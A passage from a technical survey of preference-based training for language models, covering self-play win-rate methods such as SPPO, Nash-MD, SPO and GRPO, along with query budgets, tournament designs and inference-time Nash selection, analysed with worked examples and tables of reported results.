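To rank a above c correctly 95% of the time, the learner would need about 2,150 binary queries for each response, but their true win rates differ by only 0.025, so confusing them does little harm. The harmful mistakes are between responses whose win rates differ enough to matter but are close enough for noise to reverse their order.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of the estimates matters. They sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst by average PairRM score. One version estimated each win rate from all five responses, and the other from only those two. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, the five-response version had win rates of 24.79%, 26.89% and 28.53% after the three rounds of training, and the two-response version had 23.85%, 26.91% and 28.26%. Without the correction, the gap after the third round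 was larger, 31.02% against 28.22%, though the five-response model's answers were about 10% longer.

They conclude that their method is robust to noise in the estimate. This is fair for the regression targets, but both versions used all five responses to choose the winner and loser, so the experiment doesn't show how well selection works with fewer comparisons. Neither version had label noise, because PairRM returns probabilities.

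There is some evidence that more samples produce steadier policies. Horwitz and colleagues found that win rates varied less between responses to the same prompt for policies trained with eight samples per prompt than for those from single-sample methods. However, the algorithms also differed in other ways, and the steadier policies were not necessarily better in the worst cases.

### Comparing all the responses with each other

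When the learner has already sampled several responses from π_t, it needn't draw separate opponents for each one, because the responses can serve as opponents for each other. With K responses, the learner only has to compare K(K − 1)/2 pairs, since P(y ≻ y') determines P(y' ≻ y) and a response ties with itself. That is 10 pairs for five responses, 28 for eight, and 2,016 for 64.

Comparing every pair among five responses takes 10 queries and gives each response four opponents. Sampling four fresh opponents for each response instead would take 20 queries and up to 20 more responses. Each response's estimated win rate is still unbiased under the all-pairs design, because the other four responses are independent draws from π_t.

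However, the estimates are no longer independent. Each comparison splits one point between two responses, so the K sampled win rates always average exactly 1/2. Label noise that gives one response an undeserved win also gives its opponent an undeserved loss. When all K responses are equally good, any two estimates have a correlation of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for K = 5. Five estimates for one prompt therefore contain less information than five estimates for different prompts.

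Using the same sampled opponents for two responses can also make the comparison between them more or less accurate. If preferences follow from scores, a strong opponent lowers both win rates, and this shared effect cancels in the difference between the two estimates. With cyclic preferences, sharing opponents can instead increase the variance of the difference. For example, drawing b as an opponent raises the estimate for a and lowers the estimate for c. With binary answers, the variance of the difference between the sampled win rates of a and c is 0.56/K if they face the same random opponents and 0.50/K if their opponents are drawn separately.

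Wu and colleagues average over all K responses, including the one whose win rate they are estimating. That response scores 1/2 against itself, which systematically moves the estimate 1/K of the way towards 1/2. With K = 5, a response that wins 90% of the time against the other four gets an estimate of (4 × 0.9 + 0.5)/5 = 0.82. With K = 2, 0.9 becomes 0.7.

This bias is easily removed by leaving out the self-comparison and dividing by K − 1. It is fairly harmless in training because the self-play update depends on η(P̂ − 1/2), apart from normalisation, so shrinking every estimate towards one half by 20% has the same effect as reducing the step size by 20%. But it complicates the experiment with two and five responses, because the two-response version had a smaller effective step as well as a less accurate estimate. That version also compared each response with only one other, which was the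 opposite extreme of the group rather than a random draw.

### Knockout tournaments

Doubling the number of responses roughly quadruples the queries needed to compare every pair. If the learner only needs a good response and a bad one, a knockout tournament uses far fewer queries.

The tournament described earlier, with one bracket for the first-round winners and another for the losers, takes 11 queries for eight responses instead of 28. For K responses, where K is a power of two, it takes 3K/2 − 1 queries including the final check, so 64 responses take 95 queries instead of 2,016.

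Giving each response a few chosen opponents takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair, and it keeps some of the information about intermediate responses. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. As soon as the policy finishes a response, the judge compares it with the best, median and worst responses so far. This also shortens the delay from the slowest response, which would otherwise have to be compared with all the others at the end. But the three opponents aren't random draws from π_t, so a plain average of the results would be a biased estimate of the win rate.

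| Design | Queries for 8 responses | Queries for 64 responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K − 1 fresh opponents per response | 56 | 4,032 | An independent win rate for each response |
| All pairs | 28 | 2,016 | A correlated win rate for each response |
| Best, median and worst so far | 18 | 186 | A rough ranking |
| Knockout for best and worst | 11 | 95 | One good and one bad response |
| Knockout for best only | 7 | 63 | One good response |

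A knockout tournament doesn't estimate win rates. The winner of an eight-response tournament faces three opponents in the winners' bracket, which depend on earlier results, and its record there is always three wins out of three, whether its true win rate is 0.55 or 0.95. A knockout can therefore supply data for training methods that need only a preferred and a rejected response, but not for a regression on win rates.

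One unlucky answer can also eliminate the best response. A response that beats each of the others 70% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of winning three matches in a row. In the all-pairs design, it would win an average of 4.9 of its seven matches, compared with 3.3 for each of the other seven responses if they were evenly matched with each other, so a single loss would matter much less.

When preferences form a cycle, a response's chance of winning the tournament can depend heavily on the draw, even if the oracle's answers are accurate. Suppose the learner samples a twice and b and c once each. If the draw pairs the two copies of a, b and c meet in the other match and b usually wins. Response a then wins the tournament 78% of the time and c wins 14%. If the draw instead pairs one copy of a with b and the other with c, a wins 49% and c wins 46%. Replacing each answer with the majority verdict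 increases the effect of the draw, so that a always wins under the first draw and c always wins under the second.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a single-elimination tournament to pick one of several candidate solutions. A hard draw can eliminate a strong candidate early, but the paper reports that this is rarely a concern in practice. Its example is a maths problem with one correct answer, and cycles are probably rarer in such problems than in matters of taste.

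*ArenaRL* (2026) directly compares ways of pairing responses when training agents for open-ended tasks. With groups of eight, comparing all pairs led to an average win rate of 32.9%. Single elimination with seeding, which uses an anchor to order the responses before the draw, reached 32.5%. Two more elaborate formats, Swiss rounds and double elimination, did worse. This suggests that seeding recovers most of what single elimination loses, although the 0.4-point difference doesn't show that seeded single elimination and comparing all pairs are equivalent.

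### Splitting a query budget

Suppose a developer can afford B queries in a round and wants to spend them on n prompts with K opponents each, so that B = nK. If the aim is to estimate an average over prompts, such as the gradient of a regression loss, the variance of that average is

s²/n + v/(nK) = s²/n + v/B,

where s² is the variance of the true quantity between prompts and v is the variance of one query. The second term depends only on the total budget. Using more prompts reduces the first term, so the best allocation is one opponent per prompt, provided that new prompts cost nothing.

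With a budget of 60,000 queries, s² = 0.04 and v = 0.25, the standard errors are:

| Opponents per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 0.0027 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 0.0061 |

Using five opponents per prompt reduced accuracy only slightly compared with using one, but using 50 reduced it a lot. This is one reason to doubt that hundreds of opponents per response would be a sensible use of money, even for a developer who could afford them.

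New prompts are not quite free. If adding a prompt and writing its candidate response costs c_p, and adding an opponent and making the query costs c_q, the best number of opponents is

K = √[(v/s²) × (c_p/c_q)].

With the same variances, that is 2.5 when the costs are equal and about 8 when a new prompt costs ten times as much as a new opponent. Once the developer has used all the available prompts, any remaining budget has to go to more opponents.

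The same reasoning shows when to repeat a query about the same pair. For response a, one binary query about each of 20 opponents gives a standard error of 0.11. Four queries about each of five opponents give 0.14, because repetition reduces the label noise but leaves only five draws of the opponent. With a fixed budget, asking twice about each opponent gives a lower standard error than asking once if generating an opponent uses more than about half as much of the budget as a query. Repetition never helps if the oracle returns probabilities.

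All of this assumes that errors can average out over prompts. When a developer wants to return one good response to a user's prompt, accuracy on other prompts doesn't help, so the whole budget goes into generating and comparing candidates for that prompt.

### Looking for an equilibrium at inference time

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, do this without changing the language model's weights. For each prompt, they draw N candidates from the reference policy and have a preference model compare every distinct pair once. The resulting probabilities form an N × N table like the one for a, b and c. They then look for the equilibrium of the game in which both players can choose only among these N candidates.

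This restriction removes the sum over all possible responses. The win rate of candidate y_i against any mixture π of the candidates is Σ π(y_j) P̂(y_i ≻ y_j), which has N terms, and the table already contains all the probabilities. Changing π changes only the weights, so further rounds of calculation require no new queries.

The first of the two algorithms, Best-of-Nash, uses linear programming to find the equilibrium, which is the mixture whose lowest win rate against any candidate is as high as possible. It then draws the answer from that mixture. The second, Nash Mirror Descent, starts with equal weights and applies a variant of the self-play update. In each round it multiplies the weights by exp(η P̂(y_i ≻ π)) to get a new baseline, then multiplies the baseline by the same factors to get the policy for the next round. The second multiplication uses the current win rates as a prediction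 of the next ones. The output is the average policy over all rounds, which is easy to store here because every policy is a list of N numbers.

Hosseini and colleagues emphasise that Nash Mirror Descent is faster than linear programming once the queries are complete, but both calculations take little time compared with the queries. With N = 64, the value in most of their experiments, each prompt needs 2,016 comparisons. At 1,000 tokens per comparison, on the same assumed processor, these take over five minutes with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 16 seconds with PairRM. By the same arithmetic, an 8-billion-parameter policy writes 64 responses of 400 tokens in about four seconds, though real generation is slower. The paper lists the quadratic growth in the number of queries as a limitation.

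The equilibrium of the sampled game can also be wrong because the sample is incomplete. In the three-response example, five draws from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) miss b 24% of the time. If the candidates are only a and c, the equilibrium of the sampled game is to always answer c, which loses to b in 80% of comparisons.

Their theorem for Best-of-Nash limits the duality gap to 3εC when N is at least 4C log(2/ε). ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs from the reference policy, and C, the coverage, is the largest value of 1/π_ref(y) over all possible responses. They also construct cases in which no algorithm with the same preference model can achieve a gap below εC/(2√2), so the dependence on ε and C is unavoidable in the worst case.

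The guarantee is not useful in practice for language models. C is at least as large as the number of possible responses, so the theorem would require more than 10^500 candidates in the earlier example of 100-token texts. The guarantee is weak even in the three-response example, where C is 4. With ε = 0.05, the theorem requires 60 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.6, while always answering *a* gives a gap of 0.4.

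The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Hosseini and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with a policy and a preference model of 8 billion parameters each. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the selected responses with reference answers from the datasets. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a draw. The table gives wins plus half the draws. Its last column shows the results of a simpler rule that uses the same 2,016 comparisons but returns the Borda winner, the candidate with the highest average win rate against the others.

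| Dataset | One random response | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Selecting from 64 candidates clearly helps. It is much less certain that computing an equilibrium helps, because Best-of-Nash leads the Borda rule by only 0.9 to 3.1 points, and a win rate from 100 prompts can have a standard error of almost five points. The test also measures success against fixed reference answers, whereas an equilibrium is meant to withstand the strongest rival.

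The authors attribute the similar results to their data. In 73.8% of their 64-candidate samples, the Borda winner beat every other candidate, so it was the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium consisted of that candidate alone. They argue that the equilibrium still matters in the remaining samples, where the Borda rule has no guarantee.

The same finding suggests a way to use fewer queries, because a Condorcet winner wins any knockout in which the response with the higher win probability advances. A knockout among 64 candidates takes 63 comparisons, six of which involve the winner. Comparing the winner with the other 57 candidates brings the total to 120. If it beats them all, the equilibrium is known. Otherwise, the learner can fill in the rest of the table. At the reported frequency of Condorcet winners, this would take at most about 620 comparisons per prompt on average, instead of 2,016.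 Hosseini and colleagues leave such active selection of pairs to future work.

They also compared pairwise selection with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data from the same 4-billion-parameter starting model. With 128 candidates per prompt, choosing the one the reward model scored highest gave a win rate of 64.0%, and Best-of-Nash gave 68.0%. The reward model takes 128 evaluations per prompt and the full table of pairwise comparisons takes 8,128, so the four-point gain required more than 60 times as many evaluations.

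In a final experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%. A version of the policy fine-tuned with the method of Munos and colleagues reached 41.5%. The fine-tuning lasted only one pass through the data, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. For each new prompt, the fine-tuned model generates one response and makes no queries, while the inference-time methods generate 64 responses and make 2,016 comparisons.

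## Using sampled wins as the reward in reinforcement learning

The most direct way to train a policy on comparisons is to sample a response, ask the oracle whether it beats an opponent, and use the answer as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The gradient from one comparison

Let π_θ be the policy computed by a network with weights θ, and hold the opponent π' fixed. The win rate P(π_θ ≻ π') is the sum of π_θ(y) P(y ≻ π') over all responses, and only the first factor depends on θ. Since ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), the gradient is

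∇P(π_θ ≻ π') = Σ π_θ(y) P(y ≻ π') ∇log π_θ(y).

This gradient is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so the learner can draw one response instead of summing over all of them. The win rate P(y ≻ π') only multiplies the rest of the expression, so the learner can replace it with the unbiased estimate from one opponent y' and one answer o (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). A single comparison therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

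The KL penalty adds a term of the same form, which gives the complete estimate

ĝ = ∇log π_θ(y) × [o − 1/2 − τ log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))].

Munos and colleagues use this formula with a preference model's probability P(y ≻ y') in place of o. They note that a person's yes or no would also work if someone could answer as soon as the policy had written the two responses.

In self-play, the opponent's response is also sampled from π_θ, but the gradient must still be taken with the opponent held fixed. Any policy ties with itself on average, so differentiating through both sides would always give zero.

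The 1/2 is a baseline. The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so the average of ∇log π_θ(y) is zero, and subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average gradient. It does change individual updates, because a loss now makes the sampled response less likely, while without the baseline only wins would change the policy, by making the sampled response more likely.

The three-response example shows how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) comes from a softmax over three logits. The gradient of the win rate with respect to each logit is the response's probability times (its win rate − 1/2), which gives 0.025 for a, −0.031 for b and 0.006 for c. With the baseline and without the KL term, a single comparison estimates the gradient for a's logit as either +0.25 or −0.25, and the sign is correct 55% of the time.

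| Estimate of the gradient for a's logit | Mean | Variance of one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Without a baseline | 0.025 | 0.124 |
| With the baseline 1/2 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| With the baseline, updating on both responses | 0.025 | 0.031 |

The last row is possible only in self-play, where y' is also sampled from the policy and its loss is as informative as y's win. Even then, the standard deviation is seven times the size of the gradient, and reducing the standard error to half the gradient's size takes about 200 comparisons.

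Long responses make this worse. The gradient of log π_θ(y) is a sum over tokens, and the same reward multiplies every term, so a win reinforces the weak sentences in a response along with the good ones. Only averaging over many responses separates them. The KL term is easier to assign to individual tokens, because a token cannot affect the penalties on earlier tokens. Munos and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the KL terms from earlier tokens when weighting each token's gradient.

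A baseline of 1/2 works better against some opponents than others. In self-play, it equals the policy's average reward. But a policy that beats a weak opponent 95% of the time would get a reward of +1/2 for nearly everything it wrote, and a baseline near 0.95 would remove more noise.

### Choosing the opponent

The formula works for any opponent, but the choice of opponent determines the outcome of training. Training against the reference policy alone produces a best response to it, which another policy may beat easily. Training against the current policy can cycle through policies without converging. Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, uses an opponent between these two policies.

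In its theoretical form, each round first builds a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ),

and then sets π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)). The penalised self-play update is the same except that its win rates are against π_t. This is the variant whose latest policy provably converges to the penalised equilibrium.

The mixture is hard to sample. If it were an ordinary average of two policies, the learner could toss a coin and let one model write the whole response. A geometric mixture multiplies powers of the two probabilities, and normalising the products takes a sum over every possible response. The practical version mixes the models one token at a time instead. A training step goes as follows:

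1. Draw a prompt, and draw a response y from the current policy.
2. Write the opponent's response y'. At each position, run both models on the text so far, average their logits with weight 1 − β on the current policy and β on the reference, and draw the next token from the resulting softmax.
3. Query the preference model for P(y ≻ y').
4. Change the weights in the direction of ĝ, treating the opponent as fixed.

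Mixing token by token gives a different distribution from the exact mixture. Suppose both models begin with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and "Yes" is a complete answer. After "No", the current policy adds "thanks" 90% of the time and "sorry" 10% of the time, and the reference policy does the reverse. With β = 1/2, the exact mixture produces "Yes" 62.5% of the time. It gives "No" less probability because the two models differ on which word is likely to follow. The token-by-token version mixes the first token without accounting for that later difference, so it produces "Yes" 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

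The practical algorithm differs from the theory in two other ways, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it. It takes one gradient step per opponent, whereas the theory assumes each round's optimisation is solved completely, and it sets β separately from the penalty τ. Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and β = 1 gives training against the reference policy alone.

Nash-EMA, their second algorithm, imitates fictitious play. It keeps one extra set of weights, an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights during training, instead of every past policy, and uses the averaged network as the opponent. After each step, the new average is β times the old average plus 1 − β times the current weights, so β = 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. Munos and colleagues offer averaging the networks' weights only as a first-order approximation to averaging their output distributions.

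### The summarisation experiments

Munos and colleagues tested these algorithms on TL;DR, the summarisation dataset. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons, and it agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs. A reward model of the same size reached about 76%. Every policy started from the same fine-tuned model, which was also the reference, and trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model not used in training, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

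| Weight β on the reference policy | Win rate against the reference policy | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (reference only) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

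The policy with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the experiment, by at least 53% to 47%. A small share of the reference policy in the opponent seems to help, and a large share clearly hurts. But the best value of β is uncertain. As β increases, the win rate against RLHF falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, and noise in the judging alone can't explain these changes. Differences between training runs probably matter about as much as small changes in β.

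Training only against the reference policy did surprisingly badly, even in matches against the reference policy. Poor optimisation explains this better than "preference hacking", Munos and colleagues' suggestion that the policy may have exploited quirks of the preference model. Such a policy should score well under the preference model used in training. But in the penalised payoffs they report under that model, the policy trained against the reference scored 0.933 against the reference, while the self-play policy scored 0.981, so the former failed to maximise its own objective. One possible cause is that a policy that already wins nearly every comparison gets almost the same reward whatever it writes.

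Nash-EMA was weaker. Its final policies won 46.8% of comparisons with RLHF at β = 0.999 and 32.0% at β = 0.9995. The networks with averaged weights did better, winning 47.7% and 51.0%, respectively.

These results don't establish that training toward an equilibrium beats RLHF. The equilibrium approach learned from a model of preferences and RLHF from a model of scores, and Munos and colleagues didn't tune most of the training settings. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and say explicitly that it isn't meant to show that one method is superior.

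### Rewarding a response for its wins within a batch

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues, replaces the single opponent with a batch. The learner samples several responses from the current policy, and the oracle compares them with each other. Each response's reward is its average result against the others. This is the all-pairs estimate of P(y ≻ π_t), so it is less noisy than one comparison and gives the same expected gradient.

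Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this reward, but the choice matters because the plain gradient doesn't reproduce the self-play update. In the example, the plain gradient raises a's logit four times as much as c's, because a has twice c's margin over 1/2 and is also twice as likely. The self-play update depends only on the margin. The natural policy gradient rescales the step to remove the extra factor of probability, and Swamy and colleagues note that it matches the self-play update exactly for some ways of representing the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, approximates the natural policy gradient.

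Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small decision problems and simulated robots, not on language models. Those tasks have no prompts, so SPO can compare each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones, and each update needs only one new trajectory. This doesn't work with prompts, because answers to different prompts can't be compared with each other.

Their baseline was a reward model that they kept updating with fresh comparisons during training, which is a stronger opponent than the usual reward model trained once. They compared the two methods under several kinds of preference:

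- **Cycles among three options.** They combined three populations whose members each had consistent preferences but whose overall preferences were cyclic. SPO came very close to the equilibrium for a range of population sizes. The policy trained with a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option.
- **Cycles in a continuous task.** A simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane. The oracle preferred finishing positions one slice further round a circle, and within a slice preferred positions further from the centre. The robot's finishing positions swept out full circles during training.
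- **Preferences from a true score.** SPO matched or improved on the reward model, although this setting should favour the reward model.
- **Noisy preferences.** When random errors reversed some of the oracle's answers, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others.
- **Preferences about part of a trajectory.** The robot had to collect as much reward as possible while staying under a limit in the last quarter of the episode. SPO learned to do this consistently, and the reward model often struggled.

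The noise result is a weakness for a method that queries people. A reward model pools thousands of comparisons, so errors in individual labels partly cancel before they reach the policy, whereas SPO passes each error directly into a reward. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might restore this averaging without reintroducing scores.

The theorem's guarantee applies only to the average of all the policies from training. In the robot task, the equilibrium spreads finishing positions evenly around the circle, and the robot did this only on average over training. At any one time its policy favoured some direction, and a rival could beat it by going one slice further. The practical algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data, which may be far from the equilibrium when preferences are strongly cyclic.

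### Is win rate the right target, and can training reach it?

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a model on preference data alone. It sets two conditions. First, when comparing two fixed responses to one prompt, the score must be an increasing function h of the probability that the first is preferred. Second, the score of a mixture must be the weighted average of the scores of its parts. For example, a model that behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B otherwise must score 0.3 times A's score plus 0.7 times B's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

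Any model or opponent is a mixture of models that each give one fixed response. The scores of matches between two such models therefore determine the whole evaluation, which must be the average of h(P(y ≻ y')) over prompts, responses and opponents. This average is the ordinary win rate if h(P) = P, and the average reward-model score plus a constant if h(P) = log[P/(1 − P)] and preferences are Bradley-Terry.

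The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which excludes some things a developer might reasonably care about, such as how varied the responses are. The condition also doesn't specify the opponent. In the summarisation experiment, win rates against the reference policy ranged only from 94% to 99%, while the same policies won between 15% and 60% of comparisons with RLHF. The duality gap fails the condition because its opponent is whichever rival does best against the policy. The argument therefore supports measuring win rates but gives no special reason to prefer an equilibrium.

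Zhang and Ranganath then tried to optimise win rate directly. They used PPO to fine-tune the language model Pythia-2.8b on two datasets, OpenAssistant conversations (OASST) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). For each prompt, they compared one response from the current policy with one from the starting model. They varied the function h, the strength of the KL penalty and the preference model, which gave 72 combinations.

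In some runs the same judge supplied the reward and measured the final win rate, so errors in the oracle couldn't explain a poor result. The table shows the win rates over the starting model in those runs for h(P) = P.

| Penalty τ | HH | OASST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 0.01 | 66.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.001 | 65.3% | 52.1% |

Across all 72 combinations, the win rate ranged from 34% to 70%, and no choice of h, penalty or preference model was consistently best. In some cases, a weaker penalty lowered the win rate, which could never happen with the exact solution. The exact solution's win rate could also never fall below 50%, because the starting model already ties with itself at no KL cost.

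The training loss predicted the final win rate much better than any of these choices did, and Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimisation matters more than the exact objective. Some of that correlation follows from the definition of the loss, which for the plain win rate is mostly the win rate with its sign reversed. The failures with a perfect oracle are stronger evidence for their conclusion. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running several random seeds, which takes a lot of compute but is sensible given how noisy the gradient is.

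These runs all trained against a fixed opponent, as did the weakest policy of Munos and colleagues. Self-play keeps the matches close, which may make it easier to optimise, but Zhang and Ranganath didn't test it.

### Pairwise rewards in group-based training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for training language models, already compares responses within a batch. It samples a group of K responses to each prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's mean score from each. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, multiplies the gradient of log π(y).

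If each response's score is its average result against the rest of its group, the group's mean score is always 1/2. Subtracting this mean gives the same baseline as before, so GRPO without division by the standard deviation has the same expected gradient as self-play on win rates.

Ordinary GRPO comes close to using sampled wins as the reward when K = 2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, only the order of the two scores matters, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one gets −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the reward part of the objective then matches that of Munos and colleagues, up to constants. But with fixed scores, the equilibrium is the highest-scoring response.

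*Pref-GRPO* (2025) trains image generators by rewarding each image for its win rate within the group. One experiment separates the effect of this reward from the effect of a better judge by taking an existing reward model's scores, converting them into wins and losses between every pair of images, and training on the win rates. Maximising the raw scores had made the images drift towards a dark style, and training on the win rates greatly reduced the drift. The underlying scores were unchanged and contained no cycles, so the benefit came from limiting how much the policy could gain by raising a score further.

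*ArenaRL* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips and write research reports, using a tournament to rank the responses in each group. The best response gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced in between. On its travel benchmark, the trained model won 41.8% of comparisons with answers from strong commercial models. GRPO with each response scored separately won 16.4%, no better than the model before reinforcement learning. The gap was smaller on three writing benchmarks, where ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO averaged 73.6.

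*ArenaRL* attributes the gain to pairwise judging. When the judge scores each response separately, the scores bunch together between about 0.8 and 0.9 as the policy improves, and noise in the judge is then as large as the differences between responses. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise judging, because the tournament judge also saw each response's reasoning and use of tools, while the judge for the GRPO baseline saw only the final answer.

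*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar reward for long-form text. It shuffles the responses into small groups, has a judge choose which ones advance, and awards points for each round a response survives. It repeats the tournament several times and adds up the points, which reduces the influence of a lucky grouping.

These systems use the same reward, but not to find an equilibrium. *ArenaRL* justifies its tournament as a remedy for noisy scores and does not discuss a policy that no rival can beat. Ranks and outright wins also discard the margins of victory, which can change the equilibrium. If the judge in the three-response example always gave the majority verdict, the equilibrium would move from (1/3, 2/9, 4/9) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

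With plain win rates, though, group-based training is training on the equilibrium game. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, the points where the expected GRPO update is zero correspond to symmetric equilibria of a game between the group's members. For win rates, this is the game from the first section. If every response has some probability and the update is zero, every response must win exactly half the time, so the policy is an equilibrium.

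Reaching the equilibrium is harder. The group's average win rate is 1/2 under any policy, so training cannot increase it. One response's gain is another's loss, and Gao and colleagues prove that the part of the update this produces is a rotation and not the gradient of any objective. Without a penalty, the policy circles as it does under the exact self-play update. A KL penalty, which *ArenaRL* includes, can damp the rotation.

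A diversity bonus, meant to keep the policy from settling on one answer, can fail in small groups. With K = 2, both responses earn the same bonus, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with two responses per prompt on a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. The number of distinct answers in ten attempts fell from 4.33 to 2.65. When they corrected the advantage to credit each response with its effect on the whole group, the number rose to 4.56.

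## Fitting the policy to estimated win rates

The self-play update specifies the new probability of every response, so a learner can calculate how much a response's probability should change and train the network to match, instead of using wins as rewards. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO; Wu et al., 2024) and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024) both work this way. SPPO handles the normalising constant Z_t by replacing log Z_t with a fixed number, while DNO compares pairs of responses so that Z_t cancels.

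### Turning the update into a regression

Taking the logarithm of the self-play update gives

log [π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

The left-hand side is the log-ratio of y, the change in its log-probability over one round. SPPO substitutes the sampled win rate P̂ for P and η/2 for log Z_t. It then trains the network π_θ to minimise the squared error

(log [π_θ(y)/π_t(y)] − η [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])²

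over responses drawn from π_t. With η = 1, a response that wins 90% of its comparisons has a target of 0.4, so training should multiply its probability by e^0.4, or about 1.5. A response that wins exactly half has a target of zero.

In the experiments, one round went as follows:

1. Draw five responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare them with each other using a preference model, and average each response's results to get its win rate.
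3. Keep the best and the worst response.
4. Train on the squared error for these two responses, then use the trained network as the next round's policy.

The learner generates text only at the start of the round. After that, each training step computes the probabilities of existing responses, which is much faster than generating new ones. SPPO also does not use the second network that PPO usually trains to predict rewards.

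### Replacing log Z with η/2

When the step size η is small, log Z_t is close to η/2. In the three-response example with π_t = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and η = 1, it is 0.5026. When η is large, the response with the highest win rate dominates the sum, and log Z_t approaches η times that win rate. For η = 1,000, log Z_t is about 549, while η/2 is 500. The table shows how this changes the targets.

| Response | Win rate | Exact target, η = 1 | Target using η/2, η = 1 | Exact target, η = 1,000 | Target using η/2, η = 1,000 |
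|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | +0.047 | +0.050 | +0.7 | +50 |
| b | 0.375 | −0.128 | −0.125 | −174 | −125 |
| c | 0.525 | +0.022 | +0.025 | −24 | +25 |

At η = 1, the approximation barely matters. The three targets imply probabilities that add up to 1.0026 instead of 1.

At η = 1,000, the exact update puts nearly all the probability on a and almost none on c, but the approximate target for c is positive. No policy can meet the approximate targets, because a's probability is already 1/2 and can't grow by a factor of e^50. The policy that comes closest in squared error is about (0.80, 0, 0.20). The step is far too large in both cases, raising the duality gap from 0.10 to 0.40 with the exact update and to 0.32 with the closest fit.

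Wu and colleagues estimate log Z_t as η/2 and use η = 1,000 in their experiments. They justify the estimate with two extreme cases, both with many responses. If a coin flip decides the winner of every pair, log Z_t approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, log Z_t approaches log[(e^η − 1)/η], which is 0.54 for η = 1 and 993 for η = 1,000. They chose η/2 because their method is partly a response to irrational human preferences. But in the coin-flip case all the win rates are close to 1/2, so there is almost nothing to learn. When some responses are better than others, η/2 is a poor estimate of log Z_t at η = 1,000.

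### Training toward targets that no policy can reach

Suppose a judge strictly ranks five sampled responses. Counting each response's tie with itself, the win rates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the best response has a target of +400 and the worst has −400. A log-ratio can't exceed −log π_t(y), which it reaches when the policy gives that response every time. For a 500-token response whose tokens had a typical probability of 0.6, the limit is about 255.

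Training therefore stops long before the regression is complete. Each round was a single pass through 20,000 prompts with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. As long as the log-ratios are small compared with their targets, each training step moves the weights roughly in the direction

η [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2] ∇log π_θ(y).

Apart from the factor η, this is the policy gradient from the previous section, with the sampled win rate as the reward and 1/2 as the baseline. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient method because it draws new samples only once per round.

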